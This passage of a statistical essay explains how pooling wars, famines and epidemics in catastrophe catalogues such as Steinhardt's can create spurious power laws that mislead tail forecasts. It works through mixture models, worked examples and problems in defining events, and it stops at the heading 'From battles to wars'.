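# Spurious power laws from pooling different kinds of catastrophe

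## Catastrophe catalogues and heavy tails

A catastrophe catalogue lists past disasters and their sizes, usually measured in deaths. Researchers use these catalogues to estimate how often very large disasters happen. Because such disasters are rare, researchers tend to pool every kind they can find (wars, epidemics, famines, earthquakes) and fit a single curve to the sizes. The curve is often a power law, in which a disaster ten times as large is rarer by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. But a pooled list can follow a power law even when no single kind of disaster in it does. Such a power law is spurious, and a forecaster who extends it to disasters larger than any on record can be badly wrong.

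### A list of 85 catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled one such list for his essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. He kept the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He left out genocides because the war tolls already include them, though the Taiping Rebellion still appears twice. He also left out technological disasters because their tolls were far smaller.

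He also made a stricter list of 17 events that each lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. The essay counts them as 8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics, but a table of all 17 in a draft of the essay, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, labels 5 as epidemics and 4 as wars. The counts by type below follow that table.

Steinhardt found that among events that killed more than 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed. Eleven of the 17 events have happened since 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year. If events that kill 10% are a tenth as common, they happen at a rate of 0.002 a year, or once in five centuries, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. He later used that figure as the starting point for a forecast about AI.

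The largest event since 1500 is the Second World War, at 3.1%, so the 0.002 rate for events above 10% is extrapolated from the fitted line. The whole list contains two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%). Two events in some 2,250 years is a little under half the rate on the line, which is tolerable agreement given how patchy the older records are.

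The table sets the 17 events in Steinhardt's draft beside the numbers that an exact one-over-share rule would give.

| Share of humanity killed | Events | One-over-share rule | Famines | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1% | 17 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| at least 2% | 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| at least 4% | 3 | 4.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| at least 10% | 2 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| at least 20% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

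The rule describes the 17 events fairly well, but the kinds of disaster are not spread evenly along it. All eight famines fall between 1.2% and 1.7%, and both events above 10% are plagues. This pattern depends on which death tolls are used. *Impacts of demographic catastrophes* (2013), another pooled list, puts the Black Death at 19.7% and the An Lushan Rebellion, a civil war in eighth-century China, at up to 15.4%, while Steinhardt puts the rebellion at 4.6%. With the higher figure, a war would join the plagues above 10%.

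The rule breaks down for events that kill less than 1% of humanity. Extending the line to smaller events gives 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counts only 0.08. He suggests that the true curve may be a lognormal, which bends where a power law stays straight, or that the record may be missing smaller events. The second explanation is plausible because catastrophes of every type in his data become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer.

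A third possibility is that the catalogue mixes different kinds of catastrophe. If famines, wars and epidemics each have their own typical size, and each becomes rarer with size at its own rate, the pooled data need not follow a single power law across all sizes. A straight stretch on a log-log plot could be the range of sizes over which epidemics become more common than famines.

### How to read a tail

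The chance of exceeding x is the share of events larger than x. In the strict list, 5 of 17 events exceed 2%, so the chance of exceeding 2% is 0.29. Multiplying this chance by the number of events per year gives the exceedance rate, which is the expected number of events per year larger than x. Steinhardt's 0.02 and 0.002 are exceedance rates.

The tail of a distribution covers the large events, and it is described by how fast the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x grows. In a thin tail, the chance falls at least as fast as an exponential, which drops by the same factor each time a fixed amount is added to x. A power law falls more slowly, because x has to be multiplied by a fixed amount to produce the same drop each time. For example, take events that have already passed 1% of humanity. If the excess over 1% follows an exponential with an average of one percentage point, about one such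 event in 8,100 passes 10%, compared with one in ten under the one-over-share rule, where the chance of passing a given share is proportional to one over that share.

A heavy tail here means one that follows a power law, so that the largest events dominate the total. Wars are the standard example. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1823 onward, in which the median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

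For sizes x above a threshold u, a power law has the form

chance of exceeding x = (x / u)^(−alpha)

where alpha is the tail exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into the equation of a straight line with slope −alpha. That is why researchers draw these data on doubly logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. A smaller alpha means a flatter line and a heavier tail. The threshold is there because few real quantities follow a power law all the way down. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, the usual reference on method, show that a threshold set too low biases the estimate of alpha, while one set too high throws away usable events. Steinhardt's threshold is 1%.

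With an alpha of 1, an event ten times larger is ten times rarer, and one a hundred times larger is a hundred times rarer. With an alpha of 0.5, an event ten times larger is only about 3.2 times rarer (the square root of ten), and one a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer.

The two values of alpha also distribute expected deaths differently across event sizes. At an alpha of 1, events that kill between one and ten million people account for as many expected deaths as events that kill between ten and a hundred million. At 0.5, the higher band accounts for about 3.2 times as many as the lower. Neither pattern can continue forever, because the average death toll would then be infinite. Steinhardt's line, extended to its right-hand edge, implies that an event kills everyone once in 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with a species some 300,000 years old. The line has to bend somewhere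 short of 100%, and a forecaster needs to know whether it does so before or after the event sizes that matter.

Many papers use alpha for the exponent of the density, which describes how concentrated events are around each size. The chance of exceeding x is the sum of the density from x onwards, so its exponent is lower by one. Clauset and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In the convention used here alpha is 0.53, so wars above a given size are about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size.

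Alpha can be estimated by dividing the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of each event's size over the threshold. The standard error is roughly alpha divided by the square root of the number of events. For the 17 shares in Steinhardt's table, this gives an alpha of about 1.4 ± 0.3, so his value of 1 is a little low but not unreasonable. For only the 11 events since 1500, it gives about 2.7 ± 0.8. With that slope, a 10% catastrophe comes roughly once in 20,000 years instead of once in 500. The heavy tail in this catalogue therefore comes from the six events before 1500, chiefly two plagues.

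Clauset, Shalizi and Newman advise caution with fewer than about 50 events, partly because estimates are imprecise but mainly because it is hard to tell a power law from other distributions with so little data. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on doubly logarithmic axes. A straight line on such a plot is therefore necessary for a power law but not sufficient to establish one.

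The lognormal is the most troublesome of these rivals because its tail curves downwards so gently on doubly logarithmic axes that a short stretch looks straight. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm is normally distributed, and it arises naturally when many independent factors multiply together. For the lognormal in that experiment, a straight line through the chances of exceedance at the threshold and at ten times the threshold has a slope of about 1.1, which looks like a heavy tail. But the line overstates the true chance by a factor of three at a hundred times the threshold, and by a factor of almost forty at a thousand times.

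### Reference classes and the reach beyond the data

Every such estimate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, and the choice of class can change the estimate greatly. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a philosophers' example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Based on the whole crowd, the chance that a spectator named Alfred sneaked in is 99%. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten former scouts present paid, so the chance based on that group is 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians present paid, which gives 33%. He is the only Canadian former scout there, so the class that fits him best has no other members from which to take a base rate.

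Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency.

Pooling different kinds of catastrophe assumes that one kind is evidence about another, for example that an Indian famine of 1783 is evidence about the size of the next pandemic. This assumption is easy to overlook when the catalogue already lists them together. Suppose a catastrophe has just killed 1% of humanity, and we want to estimate the chance that it will kill 10%. In the strict list, 2 of the 17 catastrophes that reached 1% also reached 10%, which gives a chance of 12%. Among epidemics alone the figure is 2 in 5, and among famines it is 0 in 8.

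That judgement has some merit. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), Steinhardt's course notes on forecasting, warns that hand-picked classes let in the forecaster's biases. Its example is an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning in 2016, based on a class of candidates who "could never be president". The notes recommend using the simplest class available, or averaging over many ways of constructing one. "All catastrophes" is a simple class, and it has 17 members, compared with 5 for "epidemics".

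Whichever class forecasters choose, they soon run out of cases. Counting past events gives a rate of zero for anything larger than the largest on record, which hardly anyone believes. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), a study of power cuts, gives the usual argument that the costliest possible blackout has probably not happened yet, so extending the observed trend to costlier blackouts is uncertain but more sensible than ignoring them. The study also argues against a tail with no upper limit and ends its own at the cost of a month-long total blackout.

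The statistical theory behind such extensions is respectable, but it comes with conditions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that data carry no information about regions they don't cover, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. The assumptions of extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, are fairly mild. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of most familiar distributions are close to generalized Pareto distributions, a family in which one shape parameter determines whether the tail is heavy, thin or ends at a maximum. A forecaster can therefore estimate the shape from moderately large events and apply it to larger ones.

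Both conditions are hard to meet with a pooled catalogue. The threshold has to be high enough, but a threshold of 1% includes eight famines that may have little bearing on what happens at 10%. The future event also has to come from the same distribution as the past ones.

People still extrapolate tails far beyond their data. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organisations, and measured their size by a weighted count of victims. Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to an alpha between 0.70 and 0.85. They estimated that an event a hundred times larger than the largest in their data would occur about once every 206 years and cost between $100 billion and $250 billion. They ran proper tests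 and found that a power law was a plausible fit to the observed incidents, but their estimate for the unseen event depends on the assumption that small incidents and catastrophes come from the same distribution.

Researchers have extrapolated furthest beyond the data for wars. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* estimates the yearly chance that a war kills everyone by fitting a wide range of distributions to records of conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000, and by fitting power laws to ever smaller portions of the tail.

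### Two claims in the word "spurious"

A process here is a mechanism that generates events, such as the spread of one kind of pathogen. Pooling events from several processes produces a mixture distribution. An apparent power law is spurious if it comes from this mixing, describes none of the individual processes, and fails beyond the observed range.

That definition makes two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the straight line is no evidence of a common mechanism, and the second is that the line will not continue past the data.

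Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026) argue in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* that heterogeneous sampling causes a group of well-known regularities. One is Taylor's law, first described in ecology, according to which the variance of a species' numbers rises as a power of their average. Allegri and colleagues show that counting things whose underlying rates vary is enough to produce it, without the special mechanisms other researchers have proposed. For each species, the variance is the sum of a term proportional to the average (counting noise) and a term proportional to its square (real variation). The curve bends where the second term takes over, which happens at a different average for each species. Plotting all the species together blurs these bends into what looks like one power law, with an exponent between 1 and 2. This exponent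 is temporary, since larger samples push it towards 2. When Allegri and colleagues grouped components with similar variability, each group's curve reappeared. Taylor's law does not concern death tolls, but pooling different kinds of catastrophe has the same effect.

An apparent power law can be useful even if no common mechanism produces it. An insurer can use it without knowing why losses follow it, as long as they continue to do so. They may well continue if the mix of processes stays the same and the spread of sizes among them is wide enough.

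Conversely, a power law with a sound mechanism can stop holding at the largest sizes. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes that in systems of limited size, a real power law gives way to an exponential cutoff, which distorts the exponent one reads from a plot of the chance of exceeding x. War may be an example. Clauset and colleagues model a conflict's deaths in one year as the previous year's deaths multiplied by a random factor, and find no significant difference in those factors between civil wars and wars between states. Yet very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, which limits their final size, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation.

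An objection to Steinhardt's figure of 0.002 has to show that the pooled line bends before it reaches 10%, or that its slope was never the one he gave. The fact that plagues and famines have different causes is only weak evidence against the figure.

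## How mixing produces an apparent power law, and how it misleads

Fitting a power law to a pooled catalogue can lead a forecaster to expect too many or too few giant disasters. If every process in the catalogue has a thin tail, the pooled line runs straight for a while and then bends down, so extending the straight part greatly overestimates the number of giant disasters. If one process has a heavier tail than the rest, the fitted slope is too steep for the largest sizes and greatly underestimates that number.

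### An exact power law from exponential sizes

Suppose every process produces disasters whose death tolls follow an exponential distribution, the standard thin-tailed distribution. Let λ be one over a process's average death toll, so a process that averages 10,000 deaths has a λ of 1/10,000. (Statisticians call λ a rate, but here it doesn't measure events per year.) The chance that a disaster from a given process kills more than x people is then e^(−λx).

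Now let λ differ between processes according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. Its density is

b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)

The shape a controls how many of the λs lie near zero, the parameter b sets the scale, and the constant Γ(a) makes the density sum to one. The chance that an event in the pooled catalogue exceeds x is the average of e^(−λx) over this density. Multiplying the two exponentials gives e^(−(b+x)λ), so the integral keeps the form it had before, with b + x in place of b. It comes to

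chance of exceeding x = (b / (b + x))^a = (1 + x/b)^(−a)

Once x is much larger than b, this is a power law with a tail exponent of a. With a shape of 1 and a b of 10,000 deaths, one event in 11 exceeds 100,000 deaths, one in 101 exceeds a million and one in 1,001 exceeds ten million. Every process in the pool has a thin tail, yet the pooled tail has an alpha of 1 and no cutoff at any size.

This happens because the mix of processes changes with event size. Processes with small averages rarely produce large events, so larger events come increasingly from processes with large averages, whose tails fall slowly. In the gamma case, the λs of events larger than x again follow a gamma distribution, with b + x in place of b. The typical average toll of the processes behind these events therefore grows linearly with x, which keeps the line straight.

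Alpha depends only on the density of λ near zero. If the density is flat there, alpha is 1. Baek, Kim and Kim (2008), in *Testing a priority-based queue model with Linux command histories*, give a similar example about waiting times, in which each person in a group works at a fixed frequency and the frequencies are spread evenly over a wide range. Each person's waiting time is one over their frequency, so the pooled waiting times follow a power law with an alpha of 1, even though each person works at regular intervals.

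That example counts each person once. In a log kept for a fixed period, someone who works twice as often contributes twice as many waiting times, and alpha becomes 2. The same applies to disaster catalogues, because a process that strikes more often contributes more events. The gamma distribution above must therefore describe the λ of a randomly chosen event, not that of a randomly chosen process. If the processes with the largest averages are also the rarest, the pooled tail is lighter than it would be if each process counted equally.

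### The heavy tail has to come from somewhere

The heavy tail in the gamma result comes from the assumptions. If λ follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, the average toll, 1/λ, also has a power-law tail. In the numerical example, about one event in 100 comes from a process that averages more than a million deaths per event, and one in 1,000 from a process that averages more than ten million. For the line to stay straight up to a billion deaths, one event in 100,000 has to come from a process that averages more than a billion.

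Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, show that a pool of exponential distributions has a power-law tail if and only if the averages of its components have one. The same is true of a pool of gamma distributions that share one shape and differ in scale. Both results require that the density of the component averages is smooth and does not oscillate forever.

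The proof uses moments, which are the averages of size, size squared, size cubed and so on. A power law has infinite moments from some power onwards, and Powers and Xu use this as their definition of a heavy tail. For an exponential or gamma distribution, the kth moment is a constant times the kth power of the distribution's average. Pooling averages these moments across components, so the kth moment of the pool is infinite exactly when the kth moment of the component averages is infinite.

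If the average tolls of different causes of disaster follow a lognormal distribution, all their moments are finite, and the pool cannot have a power-law tail, however wide the spread. If the averages have a fixed maximum, the tail is thinner still. *Modeling service-time distributions with non-exponential tails* (1999) draws the components of an exponential mixture from a beta distribution, which has a maximum, and obtains a power law multiplied by an exponential, so the tail eventually falls off exponentially. No cause of death can average more deaths than there are people, so a pool of thin-tailed disasters can follow a power law only over a limited range.

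λ is easy to confuse with its inverse, the average loss, and Powers and Xu do so in an introductory example. They describe an insurer whose policyholders' losses are exponential, with averages that also follow an exponential distribution, and they give the pooled losses an alpha of 1. That result requires the λs to be exponentially distributed, not the averages. With exponential averages, a formula later in their paper gives a tail that falls roughly as e^(−2√x), slower than an exponential but faster than any power law. The chance of a loss more than a hundred times the typical scale is one in 101 if the λs are exponential and one in 85 million if the averages are.

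*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* lists 14 mechanisms that generate power laws and describes several of them as versions of the same idea. One that could give the averages a power-law tail is exponential growth observed at a random time. If an outbreak doubles every week and has an even chance of ending each week, each further doubling halves its chance of surviving that long, so the final sizes have an alpha of 1. This is also mixing, since it pools outbreaks of different durations, but the resulting power law has a cause and should hold for as long as the growth can continue.

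Allegri and colleagues face the same requirement when they explain Zipf's law (a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank) and Heaps' law (the number of distinct words grows as a power of a text's length). Both laws follow from sampling, but only if the underlying frequencies already have a heavy tail. Allegri and colleagues check that their data are consistent with such a tail and leave its origin open. Their account of Taylor's law, by contrast, works for almost any distribution of underlying rates. A power law in death tolls is more like Zipf's law in this respect. Pooling can pass a heavy tail from the averages to the events, but a tail that continues without limit must come from something other than pooling.

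It is also impossible to tell from the pooled sizes alone how many processes produced them. An exponential distribution can come from a single simple process, but mixing gamma distributions with a shape of 2 and scales spread evenly between zero and the exponential's mean gives exactly the same distribution. Powers and Xu prove more generally that only one distribution of scales fits a given pool if the components' shape is fixed, but that a different shape can fit the same pool exactly with different scales. They recommend checking whether an apparent group of high-risk policyholders remains when the assumed shape changes, because sometimes it disappears.

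### Three thin tails that look like a power law

A straight line over a limited range requires much less than a power-law spread of averages. Consider a catalogue of disasters from three processes with exponential death tolls. The small process averages 10,000 deaths and produces 90% of events, the medium one averages 100,000 and produces 9%, and the large one averages a million and produces 1%. The pooled chance of exceeding x is

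0.90 e^(−x/10,000) + 0.09 e^(−x/100,000) + 0.01 e^(−x/1,000,000)

The table gives this chance at four sizes, and the process from which the events above each size come.

| Deaths | Chance of exceeding | Small process | Medium process | Large process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.422 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0422 | 0.1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00000045 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

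The chance falls by a factor of 10.0 between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, and by a factor of 11.5 between 100,000 and a million, which is very close to an alpha of 1. At the midpoints of these ranges the curve sags by 15% to 17%, less than the scatter in any catalogue of ordinary length. The maximum-likelihood estimate of alpha for events above 10,000 deaths tends to 1.05. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* cites a rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three factors of ten on both axes. This example reaches the lower end of that range.

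Beyond a million deaths, the line quickly stops fitting. Extending it with an alpha of 1 overstates the true chance by 36% at two million deaths and by a factor of 11 at five million. At ten million, it gives 0.00037, about 800 times the true figure of 0.00000045. Once the largest process starts to fall away, no larger one replaces it, so the pooled tail becomes an exponential with a mean of a million deaths.

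A catalogue would need thousands of events to expose the error by itself, and Steinhardt's longer list contains 85. If the line were right, about one event in 2,700 would exceed ten million deaths, so a forecaster would have to collect some 8,000 events without finding one before its absence became surprising at the usual 5% level.

Mixing can produce any exponent. If each process has an average c times as large as the last and produces 1/d as many events, the pooled line has an alpha of log d / log c. In the example both factors are ten, so alpha is 1. If the averages rose tenfold while the events became only three times rarer, alpha would be about 0.48. Each additional process extends the straight part of the line by another factor of c in size.

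Engineers deliberately use mixtures of exponentials to imitate power laws, because heavy-tailed file sizes and connection times make communication networks hard to analyse, while exponential ones are tractable. *Fitting Mixtures of Exponentials to Long-Tail Distributions to Analyze Network Performance Models* (Feldmann and Whitt, 1997) gives one method for fitting such mixtures. *Modeling and analysis of power-tail distributions via classical teletraffic methods* (2000) gives another, which can approximate a power-law tail to any desired accuracy and needs only a few exponentials for a good match. Engineers can choose the range over which the match must hold, but in the historical record of disasters that range depends on which processes happened to exist.

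*Mixtures of Exponential Distributions* (Jewell, 1982) proves that, among all finite and infinite mixtures of exponentials, the maximum-likelihood fit to a sample has a finite number of components. These mixtures include the gamma mixture, which gives an exact power law, so some finite, thin-tailed mixture always fits at least as well as the power law, even when the power law generated the data. Goodness of fit can therefore neither rule out nor establish a bend just past the largest event. The finite mixture's better fit is not proof of a bend because it comes partly from extra flexibility, and because the paper also proves that the estimate converges to the true mixture as the sample grows.

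Extending the line can still be justified. If the example included a fourth process, with an average of ten million deaths and a share of one event in 1,000, the chance of an event exceeding ten million deaths would be 0.00037, which matches the line. A catalogue of 500 events would have a 61% chance of containing no event from this process. Extending the line therefore assumes that the sequence of ever larger and rarer processes continues beyond the record. That assumption is reasonable if the list of causes is incomplete, but poor if a physical limit lies just above the largest process.

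Powers and Xu also argue for preferring heavy tails because a heavy-tailed family can fit lighter-tailed data reasonably well if its exponent is large enough, whereas a light-tailed family usually cannot fit heavy-tailed data. This is sound advice for choosing a family to fit observed losses, but it offers little protection here. The fitted alpha is close to 1, which is too small to approximate a light tail, and the fit is poor in the range where the forecaster wants to use it, though good elsewhere.

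### One heavy tail among lighter ones

The opposite error arises when the processes do have power-law tails but with different exponents. Suppose 90% of events above 10,000 deaths come from a process with an alpha of 1.5, and the other 10% from one with an alpha of 0.5. In a single power law, the average natural logarithm of size over threshold is 1/alpha. In the pool, it is 0.9/1.5 + 0.1/0.5, or 0.8, so with enough data the maximum-likelihood estimate of alpha converges to 1/0.8, or 1.25.

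| Deaths | True chance of exceeding | Fitted line, alpha 1.25 | True chance / fitted | Share from the heavier process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 1 million | 0.011 | 0.0032 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 10 million | 0.0032 | 0.00018 | 18 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 100 | 99.9% |

At 100,000 deaths the fitted line is almost right. At 100 million it understates the chance by a factor of 100. (These are chances per event; annual rates also depend on how often each process strikes.)

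The estimate goes wrong because every event counts equally in the average logarithm, and nine events in ten come from the lighter process. Most of these lie just above the threshold, so the estimate mainly describes moderately large disasters, while the heavier process dominates the far tail. Above r times the threshold, the lighter process contributes 0.9 × r^(−1.5) and the heavier one 0.1 × r^(−0.5). The two contributions are equal at r = 9, or 90,000 deaths. Beyond that, the ratio of the lighter contribution to the heavier one falls by a factor of ten with each tenfold increase in size.

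In general, the component with the smallest alpha determines the slope of the far tail, however small its share of events. The share affects only the height of the final line and the size at which that component starts to dominate. If the heavier process produced only 2% of events, it would start to dominate at 490,000 deaths instead of 90,000, but the tail would still end up with an alpha of 0.5.

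A mixture of power laws with a common threshold always curves upwards on doubly logarithmic axes, so a straight line that extends the curve's slope from any point runs below the curve beyond that point. A forecaster who extrapolates this way always expects too few giant events, up to the size where some physical limit cuts off the tail. If the mixture instead has a finite number of exponential components, the curve eventually turns down, and the same method overestimates the number of giant events.

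The largest events look like outliers to someone who trusts the line fitted to the pooled data. In a catalogue of 1,000 events from this mixture, the fitted line predicts 0.18 events above ten million deaths, but on average about three occur. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* uses the word "kings" for events even larger than an extrapolated power law predicts, and suggests that they may carry information the power law does not. A mixture is one of the more ordinary ways to produce them. An analyst who sets these events aside as outliers loses the best evidence about the process that matters most.

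The fitted exponent is little help in telling which error is present. It is 1.05 in the exponential example and 1.25 here, and with 85 events the standard error on either figure is between 0.11 and 0.14. A forecaster might reasonably take the two catalogues for samples from the same distribution. Yet at ten million deaths, the extended line is about 800 times too high in the exponential example and 18 times too low here.

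### When only the mix changes

The pooled exponent also depends on how many events each process contributes. The next table uses the same two power laws as the last example, with alphas of 1.5 and 0.5, and changes only the heavier-tailed one's share of events above 10,000 deaths.

| Share from the heavier process | Fitted alpha | Fitted chance of exceeding 100 million | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
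| 2% | 1.44 | 0.0000017 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.00018 | 0.003 |

Someone who compared a period with a 2% share and a period with a 30% share would see alpha fall from 1.44 to 0.94, and might conclude that disasters had become more prone to escalate, even though neither process had changed. The fitted line also exaggerates the increase in the chance that an event exceeds 100 million deaths. The true chance rises 15-fold, in line with the share, while the fitted chance rises about 100-fold. The fitted chance is too low in all three rows, by factors of about 120, 100 and 17.

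For the same reason, adding newly discovered events to a catalogue can wrongly lower the estimated number of extreme ones. Suppose a catalogue holds 90 events from the lighter process and 10 from the heavier one, and archivists then discover another 90 of the lighter kind. The fitted alpha rises from 1.25 to 1.36, and the number of events above 100 million deaths that the line implies for the whole catalogue drops by almost 30%. The true expected number stays practically the same, at about 0.1.

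Raising the threshold also changes the mix. At a threshold of 100,000 deaths, the heavier process supplies 53% of the remaining events, and the estimate falls to 0.73. At a million, the estimate falls to 0.53, which is close to the correct value for the far tail, but only about one event in 90 remains.

Steinhardt's strict list may contain an example. Leaving out the events before 1500 makes its tail much lighter, but it also removes the two great plagues, so the mix of causes changes along with the period. With so few events, the difference could also be due to chance.

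A larger dataset on conflict raises the same difficulty. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) collected 2,369 intervals between successive conflicts in the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. When they divided the record into five periods, alpha was about 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, where a larger alpha means fewer long intervals. They suggest that conflicts have become more frequent, or that older records miss some of them. A change in the mix of pairs could also explain the rise, because, as they point out elsewhere in the paper, a pair such as Russia and Ukraine, only about 23 years old in 2014, cannot have produced a long interval.

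### Whether one power law can stand in for several

Okamoto and colleagues propose that each pair of states generates its own power law, which would make the pooled intervals a mixture of power laws. Yet a single power law with an alpha of about 0.3 passes their test for intervals between roughly 250 and 20,000 days. To explain this, they sketch a proof that one power law can approximate a mixture of several.

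The sketch compares log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the data. It uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The inequality gives the same lower bound on the log-likelihood for the mixture and for a single power law whose exponent is the weighted average of the component exponents. When the mixture fits better than the single power law, the single power law's log-likelihood therefore lies between this bound and the mixture's log-likelihood. If the bound is close to the mixture's log-likelihood, the single power law must fit almost as well as the mixture. Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not rigorous.

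The claim is broadly right about fit. In the example with alphas of 1.5 and 0.5, the best single power law has a log-likelihood only about 0.015 per event lower than the true mixture's. Over 100 events the difference is 1.5, so the data are less than five times as probable under the mixture as under the single power law. Few analysts would abandon the simpler model for that. But the same single power law is wrong by a factor of 100 at 100 million deaths. Hardly any events are that large, so the error has little effect on the likelihood.

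The averaged exponent in the sketch is worse for this purpose than the maximum-likelihood estimate. The weighted average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.4, and a line with that exponent understates the chance of exceeding 100 million by a factor of 400.

A single power law works well when the components are nearly alike. If equal numbers of events come from power laws with alphas of 0.9 and 1.1, the fitted alpha is 0.99. Even at 10,000 times the threshold, the fit understates the true chance of a larger event by only about a quarter. Allegri and colleagues rely on this when they pool samples of the same kind, such as texts or microbial communities. Within each dataset, the samples' exponents vary around a typical value, so the pooled data keep roughly that exponent.

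Okamoto and colleagues could fit seven pairs of states separately because each had at least 20 intervals. Alpha ranged from about zero for France and Germany to 1.17 for India and Pakistan, a wider gap than between the two power laws in the example. The seven pairs may not all follow power laws. A power law passed the test for every pair, but an exponential also passed for four of them, with the range chosen to suit each model.

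The tail also depends on how researchers pool the data. Okamoto and colleagues merged the timelines of all the pairs and measured the gaps between the starts of successive conflicts anywhere in the world. Within each of their five periods, a thin-tailed exponential described these gaps better than a power law did. The same conflicts give a heavy tail when researchers collect the intervals pair by pair.

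Using a single power law for the intervals between conflicts does limited harm, because a record of about 200 years leaves little room to extrapolate beyond the fitted range. Death tolls leave much more room. The range from a threshold of 10,000 deaths to the whole of humanity spans almost six orders of magnitude, and most of the events in the catalogue fall in the lowest two.

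## Deciding what counts as one event with one cause

The examples so far took the list of events as given. People compiling a real catalogue must decide where one event ends and the next begins, and which cause to assign the deaths to. The first decision determines the sizes of events, and the second the mix of processes.

### Named conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They warn about "named conflicts", in which historians group many wars under one label even though the wars may never have formed a single event. The Mongol conquests, which span the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and the Hundred Years' War, which runs from 1337 to 1453, each become one very large entry. Such labels are more common for antiquity and the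 Middle Ages, so they can make past wars look more severe than recent ones. Cirillo and Taleb don't object to treating each world war as one event, because its battles took place within a few years of one another.

One remedy they consider is to split any conflict that lasts longer than 25 years. They admit that the length is arbitrary: "Why 25 years? Why not 17?" They also apply it loosely, since they would divide an 80-year conflict into three parts, while a strict 25-year limit requires four.

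The choice can greatly affect the number of very large events. Cirillo and Taleb date the Three Kingdoms war in China to 220–280 and give it 38 million deaths. If the deaths were spread evenly over those 60 years, a 25-year limit would split the war into two events of 15.8 million deaths and one of 6.3 million. A 17-year limit would split it into three of 10.8 million and one of 5.7 million. The war would then contribute one event above 12 million deaths if left whole, two under the 25-year limit and none under the 17-year limit.

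The 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths have a tail exponent (alpha) of about 0.67, and splitting the Three Kingdoms war at 25 years lowers it only to about 0.66. The tail becomes very slightly heavier because the split replaces one enormous event with three that are still far larger than most. A stable exponent therefore doesn't guarantee that the number of events above a given size is also stable.

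Cirillo and Taleb tested their results by drawing each death toll at random between the lowest and highest published figures, by resampling the conflicts, and by dropping up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. Alpha stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples with conflicts dropped or resampled. But none of these tests changes how the data are divided into events, and their published extract counts the Three Kingdoms war as a single 60-year conflict.

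The ten-year limit on Steinhardt's strict list excludes such long conflicts. The Three Kingdoms war is too long for the list, even though it killed 19% of humanity by Cirillo and Taleb's figures, more than the Plague of Justinian did by Steinhardt's figures. The time limit is therefore part of the reason the list has no wars that killed more than 10% of humanity.

Epidemics have the same problem. Steinhardt treats the Plague of Justinian as an event of the 540s, while *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* dates it to 541–750. Using the longer dates would remove it from the strict list, leaving the Black Death as the only event above 10%.

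### From battles to wars

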